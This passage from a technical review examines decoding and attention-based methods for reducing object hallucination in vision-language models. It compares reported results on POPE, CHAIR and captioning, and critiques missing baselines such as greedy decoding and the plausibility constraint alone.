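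With ICD, InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's COCO images rose from 80.7% to 86.4% on the random split and from 75.8% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. The baseline figures are identical to those Leng and colleagues reported for direct sampling. On the adversarial split, the model answered "yes" for slightly more of the present objects (81%, up from 79%) and far fewer of the absent ones (19%, down from 27%). A shifted threshold for answering "yes" could not produce both changes, but making sampling less random could, since random draws cause both kinds of mistake.

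Self-introspective decoding (SID), also from 2024, distorts the calculation inside the model rather than the image or the prompt. After the first few layers of the language model, it ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive and continues the amateur run with only the lowest-ranked ones. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists this step as CT²S. The amateur keeps part of the image but loses the parts that matter most for the next word. Unlike an amateur given only noise, it may therefore reproduce errors caused by irrelevant details.

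In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods against nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described COCO images in detail, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.0% to 53.3% with VCD, 52.5% with ICD and 48.9% with SID. Recall rose from 75% to about 78% with each method, so the improvement did not come from leaving objects out. On POPE, the same methods raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy by at most one percentage point, from 81.7% to 82.7% with SID. These gains are smaller than those in the original VCD and ICD papers, which used direct sampling as their baseline.

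### Shallow features

Researchers have since mostly kept the formula and looked for a better amateur. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025) propose LayerCD, which gives the language model features from the vision encoder's last layer in the true run and from its first layer in the distorted run. The last layer represents whole objects, while the first captures little more than edges and colours.

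On the adversarial split with COCO images, LayerCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.0% with direct sampling to 82.1%. The model answered "yes" for 10% of absent objects instead of 14%, and for slightly more of the present ones. Two newer models gained more, but their baselines were poor. Cambrian-8B rose from 61% to 74%, but with direct sampling it had confirmed only a third of the present objects. Molmo-7B rose from 45% to 58%. Its baseline was below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

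Tong and colleagues could not reproduce VCD's gain either. In their runs, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three splits. It also reduced recall on the adversarial split to 68%, whereas Leng and colleagues had reported a rise to 83%. The two papers' baseline accuracies agree to within 0.1 points, so the two teams probably used different versions of VCD or different settings.

### Removing text as well as image

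A distorted image is less useful late in a long caption, where hallucinated objects tend to appear. Anand and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image, and found that the two grew more similar as the caption got longer. When the two runs agree, z′ nearly equals z, so the subtraction has almost no effect.

An earlier method, M3ID, removes the image from the amateur run and strengthens the contrast as the answer gets longer. CRoPS also removes text. It combines the true run with two distorted ones:

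(1 + α + αₜ) log p − α log p₁ − αₜ log p₂

Here *p₁* comes from a run that keeps the prompt and the caption so far but only the least-attended visual tokens, as in SID. The run for *p₂* has no visual tokens and keeps only the least-attended tokens of the prompt and the caption so far. The number of tokens it keeps starts at about ten and increases slowly. Without the key words, this run can't continue the caption as the full model would, so its predictions stay different from the full model's until the caption ends.

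The weight α stays at 1, while αₜ grows with the token's position *t*. The formula for αₜ simplifies to e^(γt) − 1. With γ = 0.02, αₜ is 1.7 at the 50th token, 6.4 at the 100th and 54 at the 200th. By the 200th token, the ranking depends almost entirely on the difference between the runs, and the text probably stays sensible largely because of the plausibility constraint.

With CRoPS, 39.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions named an object that was not in the image, down from 57.0% with nucleus sampling. The share of all named objects that were absent fell from 17.0% to 10.2%, and recall rose slightly to 76.3%. On Qwen2-VL, a newer model that hallucinated less to begin with, the share of such captions fell from 33.2% to 26.9%. Average accuracy on POPE rose by about two points for each of the three models tested.

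The choice of text tokens seems to matter. With only the second distorted run, 43.2% of captions contained an object that was not in the image when attention determined which tokens to keep, and 50.7% did when the tokens were chosen at random. Combining SID with M3ID gave 45.1%, so adding a second amateur does not by itself explain the result.

### Masking part of an X-ray

Co-occurrence can also cause hallucinations in radiology reports. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) often comes with fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema), so a model that detects the first may report the second without evidence. In *CWCD*, Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having the model write the report in eight separate parts, such as the heart, the lungs and the abdomen. For each part, the amateur run receives the X-ray with the relevant regions blacked out. The contrast then boosts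 findings that depend on those regions, but not findings that remain just as likely without them.

CWCD is not training-free, because each part has its own small set of trained weights added to LLaVA-Rad, a VLM for chest X-rays. It also requires boxes marking the regions to mask. For the 912 X-rays in the main test, these boxes came from records of where radiologists had looked and what they had marked as abnormal. CWCD therefore received information about the findings that the other models did not.

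The main measure, F1-RadGraph, compares the findings and anatomy in a generated report with those in a reference report. CWCD scored 28.0, against 24.1 for LLaVA-Rad trained to write the whole report at once. But writing the report in eight parts without contrast scored 27.3, so contrastive decoding added only 0.7 points. Adding contrast to the model that writes the whole report at once gave a similar gain of 0.6, but lowered a second measure, based on 55 diagnostic labels, from 62.1 to 60.0. On those labels, CWCD had higher precision than LLaVA-Rad (68.6% against 65.5%) but lower recall (61.1% against 63.4%), meaning that a smaller share of the findings it reported were false, but it missed more real ones.

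A second collection of X-rays had no such annotations, so a trained detector supplied the boxes. CWCD still led LLaVA-Rad by 35.7 to 33.4. In a University at Buffalo press release by Page (2026), the team calls the project exploratory and says the method needs further work before clinical use.

### The cost of extra passes

VCD, ICD and LayerCD run the language model twice for every token. SID also runs it twice, but most of the second run processes a much shorter sequence. CRoPS runs it three times, two of them on shortened input. CWCD runs it twice per token and also reprocesses the X-ray and prompt for each of the eight parts.

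Anand and colleagues timed several methods on the captioning test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, all on the same type of graphics processor, an Nvidia A100. They included beam search, an older technique that develops several candidate answers in parallel (here, five) and keeps the most probable.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 215 | 57.0% |
| Beam search | 531 | 50.7% |
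| VCD | 550 | 53.3% |
| SID | 510 | 48.9% |
| CRoPS | 652 | 39.5% |

SID, which has a shorter second run, took only 7% less time than VCD. Beam search, which uses no distorted input, produced fewer captions with hallucinations than VCD and took slightly less time. CRoPS took three times as long as sampling. Anand and colleagues suggest running the passes in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce computation.

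## What controlled tests found about contrastive decoding

A benchmark gain from contrastive decoding could come from the subtraction, the plausibility constraint or less random sampling. Two teams tried to isolate the effect of the subtraction by replacing it with something containing no information about the image, such as random noise or a constant, and measuring how much of the gain remained.

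In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang argued that VCD, ICD and SID owe their gains on POPE to two side effects. The subtraction makes the model say "yes" more often, which raises accuracy if the model was saying "no" too often. The constraint makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which is more accurate on yes/no questions. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues extended this critique to the model's internal calculations and ran more tests on captions.

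### A push towards "yes"

Yin and colleagues built two deliberately spurious methods that make a model say "yes" more often without running it on a distorted input. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. They compared both with VCD and SID under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percentages. The hallucination rate is the share of questions about absent objects that the model answered "yes" to, calculated from the reported accuracy and yes-ratio.

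| Method | COCO random: accuracy | COCO random: hallucination rate | COCO adversarial: accuracy | COCO adversarial: hallucination rate | GQA adversarial: accuracy | GQA adversarial: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 9.0 | 80.9 | 23.1 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 7.8 | 81.9 | 21.2 | 78.0 | 35.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 4.5 | 82.3 | 15.6 | 79.9 | 27.9 |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6 | 2.6 | 83.7 | 10.3 | 80.5 | 25.4 |
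| "Yes" when close | 89.6 | 4.6 | 83.6 | 16.5 | 76.4 | 39.5 |

On COCO's random split, the rule for close calls beat VCD and produced fewer hallucinations. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes" for only 76% of the objects present in that split, so answering "yes" more often corrected many misses. On COCO's adversarial split, VCD more than doubled the hallucination rate. On GQA, the model already answered "yes" to 54% of the adversarial questions, and every method in the table lowered its accuracy.

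Contrastive decoding pushes answers towards "yes", whether or not the object is there, when the distorted run it subtracts leans towards "no". VCD relies on the noisy image triggering hallucinations, but when Yin and colleagues scored the noisy run alone on COCO's random split, it answered "yes" to only 28% of the questions, compared with 39% for the run on the original image. The noise mostly hid objects. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted four uncut fruits in a picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

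The accuracy of the rule for close calls rises and falls on much the same data as VCD's. This is better evidence that VCD works like the spurious methods than equal accuracy would be, since two methods can reach the same score by correcting different questions. A well-chosen cutoff would also inflate the rule's accuracy.

### What the constraint does alone

When a method samples its answers, the constraint can raise accuracy even without a distorted run. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a photograph without a cell phone contained one. It gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β at its usual value of 0.1, the constraint removes every token with a probability below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model always answers "no".

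Yin and colleagues tested three models on GQA, using sampling with the constraint but without the subtraction. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for full VCD. They write that the constraint contributes about 2.5 points and accounts for nearly all the gains, which overstates their own results. On COCO's random split, the constraint raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD raised it to 87.8%. The push towards "yes" could explain the difference, because VCD raised the yes-ratio from 39.8% to 46.4% and the constraint left it unchanged. Greedy decoding scored 87.1%, so VCD's gain was 4.2 points over sampling but only 0.7 points over greedy decoding.

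With LLaVA-1.5-7B, ICD's accuracy, F1 and yes-ratio match those of the constraint alone to the last decimal on all six COCO and A-OKVQA splits. Such an exact match is suspicious. Either the misleading instruction changed almost no answers, or someone copied one set of figures into the wrong row.

Greedy decoding was also the stronger baseline outside POPE. On MME's perception questions, it scored 1,475 alone, 1,390 with VCD and 1,396 with SID. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

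### Reading the answer layer by layer

If contrastive decoding corrects hallucinations, it should push a wrong "yes" towards "no" more strongly than it pushes a correct "yes". Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with POPE's 9,000 COCO questions. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state after each layer, as though the model had stopped there. At every layer they calculated

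margin = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

for the true run and the distorted run. The true margin minus the distorted margin is the shift, which is what contrastive decoding adds to the true margin when α is 1. A positive shift favours "yes".

The test covers only questions that the model answered "yes" with greedy decoding: 3,453 correct answers and about 260 hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues ranked these answers by how strongly the shift pushed them towards "no". They summarised the ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 means that the shift is unrelated to hallucination, and 1 means perfect separation. At the last layer the results were:

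| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD made nearly all the hallucinations more likely, by almost as much as it shifted the correct answers. ICD made most hallucinations less likely, but the median margin was 3.16, so a shift of 0.17 would rarely change an answer. SID separated hallucinations from correct answers best, though it still made most hallucinations more likely.

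A low AUC could also mean that the test was too crude to detect a real effect. To check, Bendre and colleagues constructed an artificial shift that depended on whether the object was present, and the same test gave it an AUC of about 0.89. They also added small amounts of such a shift to the shift each method produced. The test detected amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' own shifts.

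The model contains the information a selective correction would need. By layer 8, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states could predict whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.96. VCD's average shift on hallucinations stayed near zero through layer 12, peaked at 17.9 at layer 19 and shrank to 3.3 by the end. This delay is weak evidence against the method, as Bendre and colleagues acknowledge, because a late correction can still be well informed.

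They suggest that the subtraction cancels useful information because the distorted run contains it too. This fits ICD, which leaves the image intact. A classifier trained on ICD's distorted run could still tell whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.94. For VCD and SID, the AUC was about 0.8. Their distorted runs had lost some of the information, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

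### A constant in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues then dropped the distorted run and added the same number to the "yes" margin on all 9,000 questions, which only moves the threshold for saying "yes". Greedy decoding was 85.49% accurate. VCD and ICD both scored 85.04% and SID scored 85.89%, while the best constant, about 0.84, reached 86.86%.

They chose that constant by its accuracy on the same questions they used for the comparison. This gives it an advantage, though probably a small one, because they tuned only one number on 9,000 questions. A second version of the control avoids this problem by replacing each method's shifts with their average, which doesn't depend on the correct answers. This raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, and lowered it by 0.11 points for ICD. So for VCD and SID, varying the shift from question to question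 lowered accuracy overall.

Bendre and colleagues' averages suggest that the margin did not shift uniformly, although they describe it as doing so. VCD shifted the margin by an average of about 3.6 on questions the model answered "yes" and 1.23 overall. If the overall figure covers all 9,000 questions, the shift on those answered "no" must have averaged about −0.4. The same calculation gives about −1.0 for SID. Both methods therefore tended to strengthen whichever answer the model already preferred, which does not help when that answer is wrong.

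The comparison was also slightly unfair to SID, because Bendre and colleagues tuned the threshold for ordinary decoding but not for SID. Since SID pushes correct answers towards "yes" more than it pushes hallucinations, it might have done better with a stricter threshold.

### Captions

Yes/no questions reveal little about long descriptions, where the model makes hundreds of choices in a row. Bendre and colleagues asked three models to describe 500 COCO images in detail. They compared the contrastive methods with greedy decoding and with sampling under the constraint alone. The percentages of captions that mentioned an absent object, with β at 0.1, were:

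| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on all three models. VCD includes the same constraint as the fourth row, so its subtraction step seems to have raised the hallucination rate on Qwen2.5-VL by about five points. With 500 images, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the small gap between SID and greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 could be due to chance. Bendre and colleagues include ICD in their conclusion about captions but report no caption scores for it. They also don't report recall or caption length, so greedy captions may have scored better partly because they named fewer objects.

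The constraint does not turn sampling into greedy decoding at VCD's usual setting, β = 0.1. Bendre and colleagues measured how much vocabulary LLaVA-1.5's sampled and greedy answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at the much stricter β = 1.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found that five contrastive decoding methods all made LLaVA-1.5's sampled captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numerals and words for position. They then had the model continue captions from either a plain opening or one with extra description but no extra objects. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image from 20.0% to 31.7%, although both sets were equally long. A contrastive method could therefore worsen a caption's score indirectly, by adding description, even if it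 chose object words well.

### Noise in place of the contrast

For captions, Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustments with random numbers. They recorded how much VCD changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens at each step, then drew random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. They kept the plausibility constraint and averaged three runs. With the random numbers, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 57.2% with VCD. With random numbers matched to SID instead, the rate was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

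VCD's adjustments had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, so the noise run was close to sampling with the constraint alone, which scored 53.4%. The two-point difference between those runs is probably chance, because random noise should not improve a caption. VCD still scored about four points worse than the constraint alone, which suggests that its real adjustments did not help on this test and may have done harm. The evidence against SID is weaker, because its result matched that of random noise, which shows only that its adjustments brought no measurable benefit.

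### How far the conclusion reaches

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the adjustments carry no signal specific to hallucination. Their layer analysis covers one model from 2023 and one benchmark, with about 260 hallucinated answers, and they note that larger models might behave differently. Their evidence consistently supports the conclusion for VCD, but some of their results for SID count against it.

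An AUC of 0.691 is well above chance. The paper dismisses it because hallucination accounts for less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts, but that percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed within each group, the same AUC with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers would correspond to about 11%.

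In captions, SID also raised the scores of real objects more often than those of hallucinated ones. The table shows the percentage of object words whose scores SID raised, both for words that appeared in the captions and for all object words among the ten most likely candidates at each step.

| Model | Real, in captions | Hallucinated, in captions | Real, among candidates | Hallucinated, among candidates |
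|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.8 | 51.1 | 58.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 51.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 90.6 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 56.2 |

The candidates give a fairer picture of SID's effect than the captions do, because a word whose score fell was less likely to reach the caption. Bendre and colleagues emphasise that SID increased the scores of more than half of the hallucinated words in the captions, but a higher score doesn't always make a word more likely, because token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If SID raises the score of "lamp" by more than that of "chair", "chair" becomes less likely relative to "lamp" even though both scores went up. On all three models, VCD increased the scores of hallucinated objects in the finished captions more often than those of real ones, so it showed no such advantage.

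Chen and colleagues measured these differences directly. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about COCO images, each with one present object and four absent ones, including objects that often accompany what the image shows. For each question they calculated how much the subtraction increased the right answer's lead over the average wrong one, using the scores before the constraint. They tested VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC, a related method that alters the visual tokens according to the attention they receive. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

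| Method | Average increase in lead (logits) | Questions where the lead grew | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 | Errors corrected / introduced, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 / 100 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 / 8 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 / 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 / 15 |

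VCD again did not help, while the other methods appear to help. However, ICD lowered accuracy on InstructBLIP-7B from 47.2% to 41.7%. AvisC raised accuracy on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested with these questions.

However, the right answer's lead can grow even if the distorted run supplies no correction. A run that scored all five options equally would still widen the gaps between them, increasing the right answer's lead wherever it was already ahead of the average wrong answer. Accuracy under sampling could then rise without any change in the ranking. Chen and colleagues compare accuracy only with sampling, so their results for ICD and AvisC do not rule this out. The explanation fits SID less well, because its accuracy fell when α rose to 3, whereas wider gaps alone would have kept improving it. SID evidently changes the ranking, sometimes for the better and sometimes for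 the worse.

Papers on newer methods do not always compare them with greedy decoding, and Anand and colleagues did not do so for CRoPS. Its hallucination rate of 39.5% on LLaVA-1.5's captions is well below the 50.0% that Bendre and colleagues measured for greedy decoding, and the four other CRoPS settings that Anand and colleagues tried gave between 40.7% and 43.5%. Recall did not fall, so this is the best evidence that a contrastive method can improve captions, but a greedy run under the same conditions is needed to confirm it.

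The evidence for CRoPS is weaker on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 83.9% accuracy on COCO with CRoPS, but about 85.5% with greedy decoding alone in both Yin's and Bendre's experiments. Differences in prompts or software could explain part of that gap.

*Watermarking for Factuality* (2025) contrasts layers of the same model and also keeps the plausibility constraint, so a comparison with the constraint alone would be informative there too. *MAD* (2026) treats a contrast strength of zero as ordinary greedy decoding, so the missing baseline is easy to get.

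### Controls for a new decoding method

The experiments suggest a set of comparisons for any method that changes token scores. Each comparison should use the same model, prompts, images and length limit as the method being tested.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with no other change | The method only makes sampling less random |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint alone | The gain comes from discarding unlikely tokens |
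| A constant added to the "yes" margin, chosen on separate questions | The method only moves the threshold for "yes" |
| Random adjustments with the same mean and spread | Any disturbance of that size would do as well |
| Beam search with a similar running time | The extra computation would help as much without a distorted input |

Caption tests also need to report recall and length alongside these controls. Yin and colleagues ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method makes wrong. Chen and colleagues' counts show why this matters. SID corrected more errors than AvisC (288 against 255) but ended with lower accuracy because it introduced 81 new errors, against AvisC's 15.

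## Adjusting attention and layers during generation

Contrastive decoding changes the scores from the model's last layer. Another group of methods acts earlier, while the layers are still calculating the next token. Most of these methods either give the image more weight in attention or weaken parts of the network that seem to make the answer less faithful to the image. They are usually based on the assumption that models hallucinate because they give the image too little attention, and even less as the answer gets longer. Researchers call this visual neglect.

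### Evidence for visual neglect

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) had InstructBLIP describe the images in AMBER and measured how much each input token contributed to each word. They used relevancy maps, which trace contributions through all the layers, because the attention weights in a single layer can be misleading. The image contributed a smaller share for hallucinated objects than for real ones, and its share fell as the description got longer. The model also gave hallucinated words lower probabilities. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* similarly reports that hallucinations are frequent where attention to the image is weak relative to attention to text.

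Part of the decline happens because the number of text tokens grows while the number of visual tokens stays fixed. InstructBLIP gives its language model only 32 visual tokens. If the prompt has 10 tokens and every token receives equal attention, the image's share is 76% at the first word and 23% after 100 tokens of generated text. The share would therefore fall even in a model with no tendency to neglect the image. For LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 visual tokens, the share would fall from 98% to 84% under the same assumptions.

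Position may also explain why hallucinated words draw less on the image, since they tend to come late, when every word draws less on it. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that an object's position predicts hallucination better than attention to the image does. If, as they suggest, models add plausible objects after describing everything they recognised, low attention to the image could be a by-product. Increasing that attention would then not necessarily help the model recognise anything more.

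### PAI

PAI, which Liu, Zheng and Chen introduced in 2024, increases attention to the image directly. Each attention head derives its weights from raw scores, one for every earlier token. When the model predicts a new token, PAI changes the raw scores of the image tokens:

new score = score + α × |score|

The absolute value ensures that negative scores rise too. Suppose an image token and a text token both have a score of 2, so they get equal weight. With α = 0.5, the image token's score becomes 3, and its share of their combined weight rises from 50% to 73%.

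PAI then runs the model a second time without the image and combines the two runs as γ log p − (γ − 1) log p′, where p and p′ are the probabilities with and without the image. At the usual γ of 1.1, this is VCD's formula with α = 0.1, a tenth of VCD's usual strength. The second run makes PAI about as slow as VCD. Wu and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds per token for both, compared with 30 for greedy decoding.

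Unlike VCD, PAI clearly beats greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5's captions. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, found that PAI cut the share of captions mentioning an absent object from 49.8% to 35.6%, and Wu and colleagues found a drop from 57.6% to 37.4%. Average accuracy on POPE's COCO questions barely changed (86.9% to 87.1% in Guo's tests).

Some of the improvement in captions comes with a loss of detail. In Guo's tests, LLaVA-1.5's recall fell from 81% to 75%. Wu and colleagues found that PAI reduced the share of Shikra's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 48.5% to 21.4%, but the share of annotated objects the descriptions covered also fell, from 51% to 34%.

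PAI can also make the model repeat itself. For a picture of red scissors, LLaVA-1.5 with PAI wrote over and over that the scissors were on a table and the handle was visible. Across all its captions, the share of six-word sequences that were repeats rose from 0.2% to 2.7%. Wu and colleagues point out that repetition lowers CHAIRᵢ when the scoring program counts every mention. If a caption names ten objects and two are not in the picture, CHAIRᵢ is 20%. Mentioning a real object ten more times halves it to 10% without correcting anything. CHAIRₛ doesn't have this flaw, because a caption with one absent object counts as hallucinated however often it repeats the others.

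### OPERA

OPERA, also from 2024, looks for a pattern in the attention that the answer's tokens pay to one another. Its developers noticed that a few tokens, often punctuation marks, attract attention from nearly everything that follows. They called these summary tokens, on the theory that the model gathers earlier information there and then relies on the summary instead of the image. OPERA tries to avoid such reliance in three steps:

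1. It runs beam search. In each candidate answer it takes the attention weights among the most recent tokens and multiplies them by a scale factor σ.
2. For each recent token, it multiplies together the scaled weights that later tokens give it. The largest product is the penalty φ, and OPERA subtracts αφ from the candidate's score.
3. If the same token keeps producing the largest product, OPERA returns to that token, discards what followed and picks a different continuation.

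Fazli and colleagues ran OPERA with five beams, σ = 50 and α = 1. It rolled back when the same token came up 15 times, up to a limit of five rollbacks. With σ = 50, five later tokens that each give an earlier token a weight of 0.04 produce a penalty of 2⁵ = 32, while weights of 0.01 produce a penalty of only 0.03. The penalty therefore hardly affects ordinary text but is severe when several tokens in a row depend on the same one.

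Published results conflict on whether OPERA helps. Fazli and colleagues report that it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an absent object from 55.2% to 44.6%, while recall rose from 74% to 79%. Wu and colleagues report that this share rose from 57.6% to 70.4%, with heavy repetition in the output. They say they used greedy decoding for every method, but OPERA uses beam search, so the two studies' set-ups probably differed. In Wu's tests, Shikra's captions also lost a lot of detail with OPERA. The F1 score for the objects in them fell from 72 to 54, although the share of named objects that were absent rose by only three points. LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy was 85.3% with OPERA and 85.2% with greedy decoding.

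OPERA's favourable result needs to be compared with beam search, which may account for much of the gain. Beam search alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption hallucination rate by about six points in Anand and colleagues' tests. OPERA is also slow, taking 464 milliseconds per token in Wu's measurements, about 16 times as long as greedy decoding.

### CAAC

Fazli and colleagues' method, confidence-aware attention calibration (CAAC), first spreads attention more evenly over the image, then increases attention to the image when the model's confidence is low. The first step is meant to correct the model's bias towards certain image positions, whatever they show. When the image was plain black, fewer than 10% of its tokens accounted for more than half of the image's relevancy.

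To correct this, CAAC records the weight *bⱼ* that each image token receives when the picture is blank, and computes a factor *cⱼ* that is larger for neglected tokens. For a real image, it changes the weight *wⱼ* to

(1 − β) wⱼ + β cⱼ wⱼ, where cⱼ = (Σb / Σ(1/b)) / bⱼ

It applies this in the first 10 of 32 layers, with β = 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.5 for InstructBLIP.

Multiplying the blank image's weights by these factors evens them out but shrinks their total, although Fazli and colleagues state that the total is preserved. For example, if two tokens have blank weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the factors are 0.1 and 0.3. Both weights become 0.03, so the total drops from 0.4 to 0.06. Unless the software rescales the weights afterwards, the first step reduces attention to the image, which the second step is meant to increase.

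The second step applies only when the model gives its most probable token a probability *p* below 0.25. CAAC then recalculates the token after multiplying the image tokens' raw attention scores by

λ = λₘᵢₙ p + λₘₐₓ (1 − p)

With λₘᵢₙ = 1 and λₘₐₓ = 1.5, λ lies between 1.375 and 1.5 whenever the step applies, so the strength of the adjustment barely varies. Because the formula lacks PAI's absolute value, it makes negative scores more negative and reduces attention to those tokens. About 14% of tokens needed the second calculation.

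The caption results, with up to 512 tokens allowed, were:

| Model | Captions with an absent object | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% → 39.2% | 73.8% → 73.9% | 103.9 → 81.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6% → 37.4% | 71.1% → 72.6% | 111.2 → 88.4 |

The captions became about 20% shorter, though Fazli and colleagues describe the reduction as "a few percent". Their tests on AMBER with a limit of 64 tokens suggest that length is not the main reason for the improvement. In those tests, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.0% to 19.7%, and coverage rose from 44.5% to 45.4%.

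Fazli and colleagues do not say whether their baseline used greedy decoding. With CAAC, LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.1%, but greedy decoding alone reached about 85.5% in Yin's and Bendre's experiments, so CAAC may add nothing on yes/no questions. CAAC's second step can rarely affect these answers, because when only "yes" and "no" are plausible, one of them almost always has a probability above 0.25. The caption results are more promising, since 39.2% is well below the 50% to 58% other teams report for greedy decoding.

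### CausalLens

PAI and CAAC treat every attention head in a layer alike. *CausalLens* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some heads carry visual information more reliably and that only these need strengthening. The method splits each head's output into the parts that come from the image, the user's text and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. It then scores each head by its sensitivity, which depends on how much the head's attention varies across the image. A head that concentrates its attention on a few patches therefore scores higher than one that spreads it evenly.

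In layers 10 to 20, CausalLens shifts the outputs of sensitive heads towards the image part and away from the system prompt. The size of the shift depends on the head's sensitivity and on a strength setting λ, which worked best at about 0.15 on Qwen2-VL. A further correction preserves the shift when the model merges the heads' outputs. According to the supplement to *CausalLens*, the method shifts away from the system prompt because that prompt attracts over 60% of the attention, and because suppressing the user's text instead would make the model worse at following instructions.

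An earlier method, VAF, makes a similar change without choosing heads. In layers 8 to 15, it multiplies the image's contribution by 1.15 and the system prompt's by 0.9. The two methods score similarly, which suggests that choosing heads adds little. On POPE's adversarial COCO questions, Qwen2-VL scored 86.9 with VAF and 86.9 to 87.1 with CausalLens, depending on λ. LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.2% on the popular COCO split with CausalLens, one point above Guo's result with greedy decoding, though differences between the two set-ups could explain the gap.

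Ji and colleagues report that disabling the most sensitive heads severely harmed performance. This shows that the model needs those heads, but not that strengthening them reduces hallucination. A better control would strengthen the same number of heads chosen at random. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested long answers. The method needs only one run and takes only 4% longer than ordinary decoding.

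### FADE

In each layer of the language model, a feed-forward network follows the attention module and processes each position separately. Earlier research on text models suggests that feed-forward networks store facts. Guo and colleagues think they also supply the language priors that cause hallucination, and their method, FADE, weakens them.

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens on 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which LLaVA-1.5 answered 10 wrongly, to measure how far each module moved the model towards the right answer. Attention helped a little, by an average of 1.2 logits on questions the model answered correctly and 0.8 on the others. The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 added 8.4 logits when the model was right and subtracted 3.5 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that these networks override correct visual evidence.

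That conclusion is too strong. The test sorted questions by whether the final answer was right, so whichever modules most influence the answer will appear to help in one group and harm in the other. It doesn't show whether the harmful influence came from language priors or from a misread image. The same networks also provided most of the support for correct answers, and FADE weakens that support too.

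FADE changes a single layer. If *h* is the hidden state after attention and FFN(*h*) is the feed-forward network's output, the new hidden state is

h + (1 − α) FFN(h)

An α of 0 leaves the layer unchanged and an α of 1 removes the network's contribution. For LLaVA-1.5, Guo and colleagues used α = 0.6 at layer 18 on POPE, α = 1 at layer 20 for captions, and α = 0.02 at layer 17 on MME. The table gives their results for greedy decoding, PAI and FADE, with POPE's F1 averaged over its three splits.

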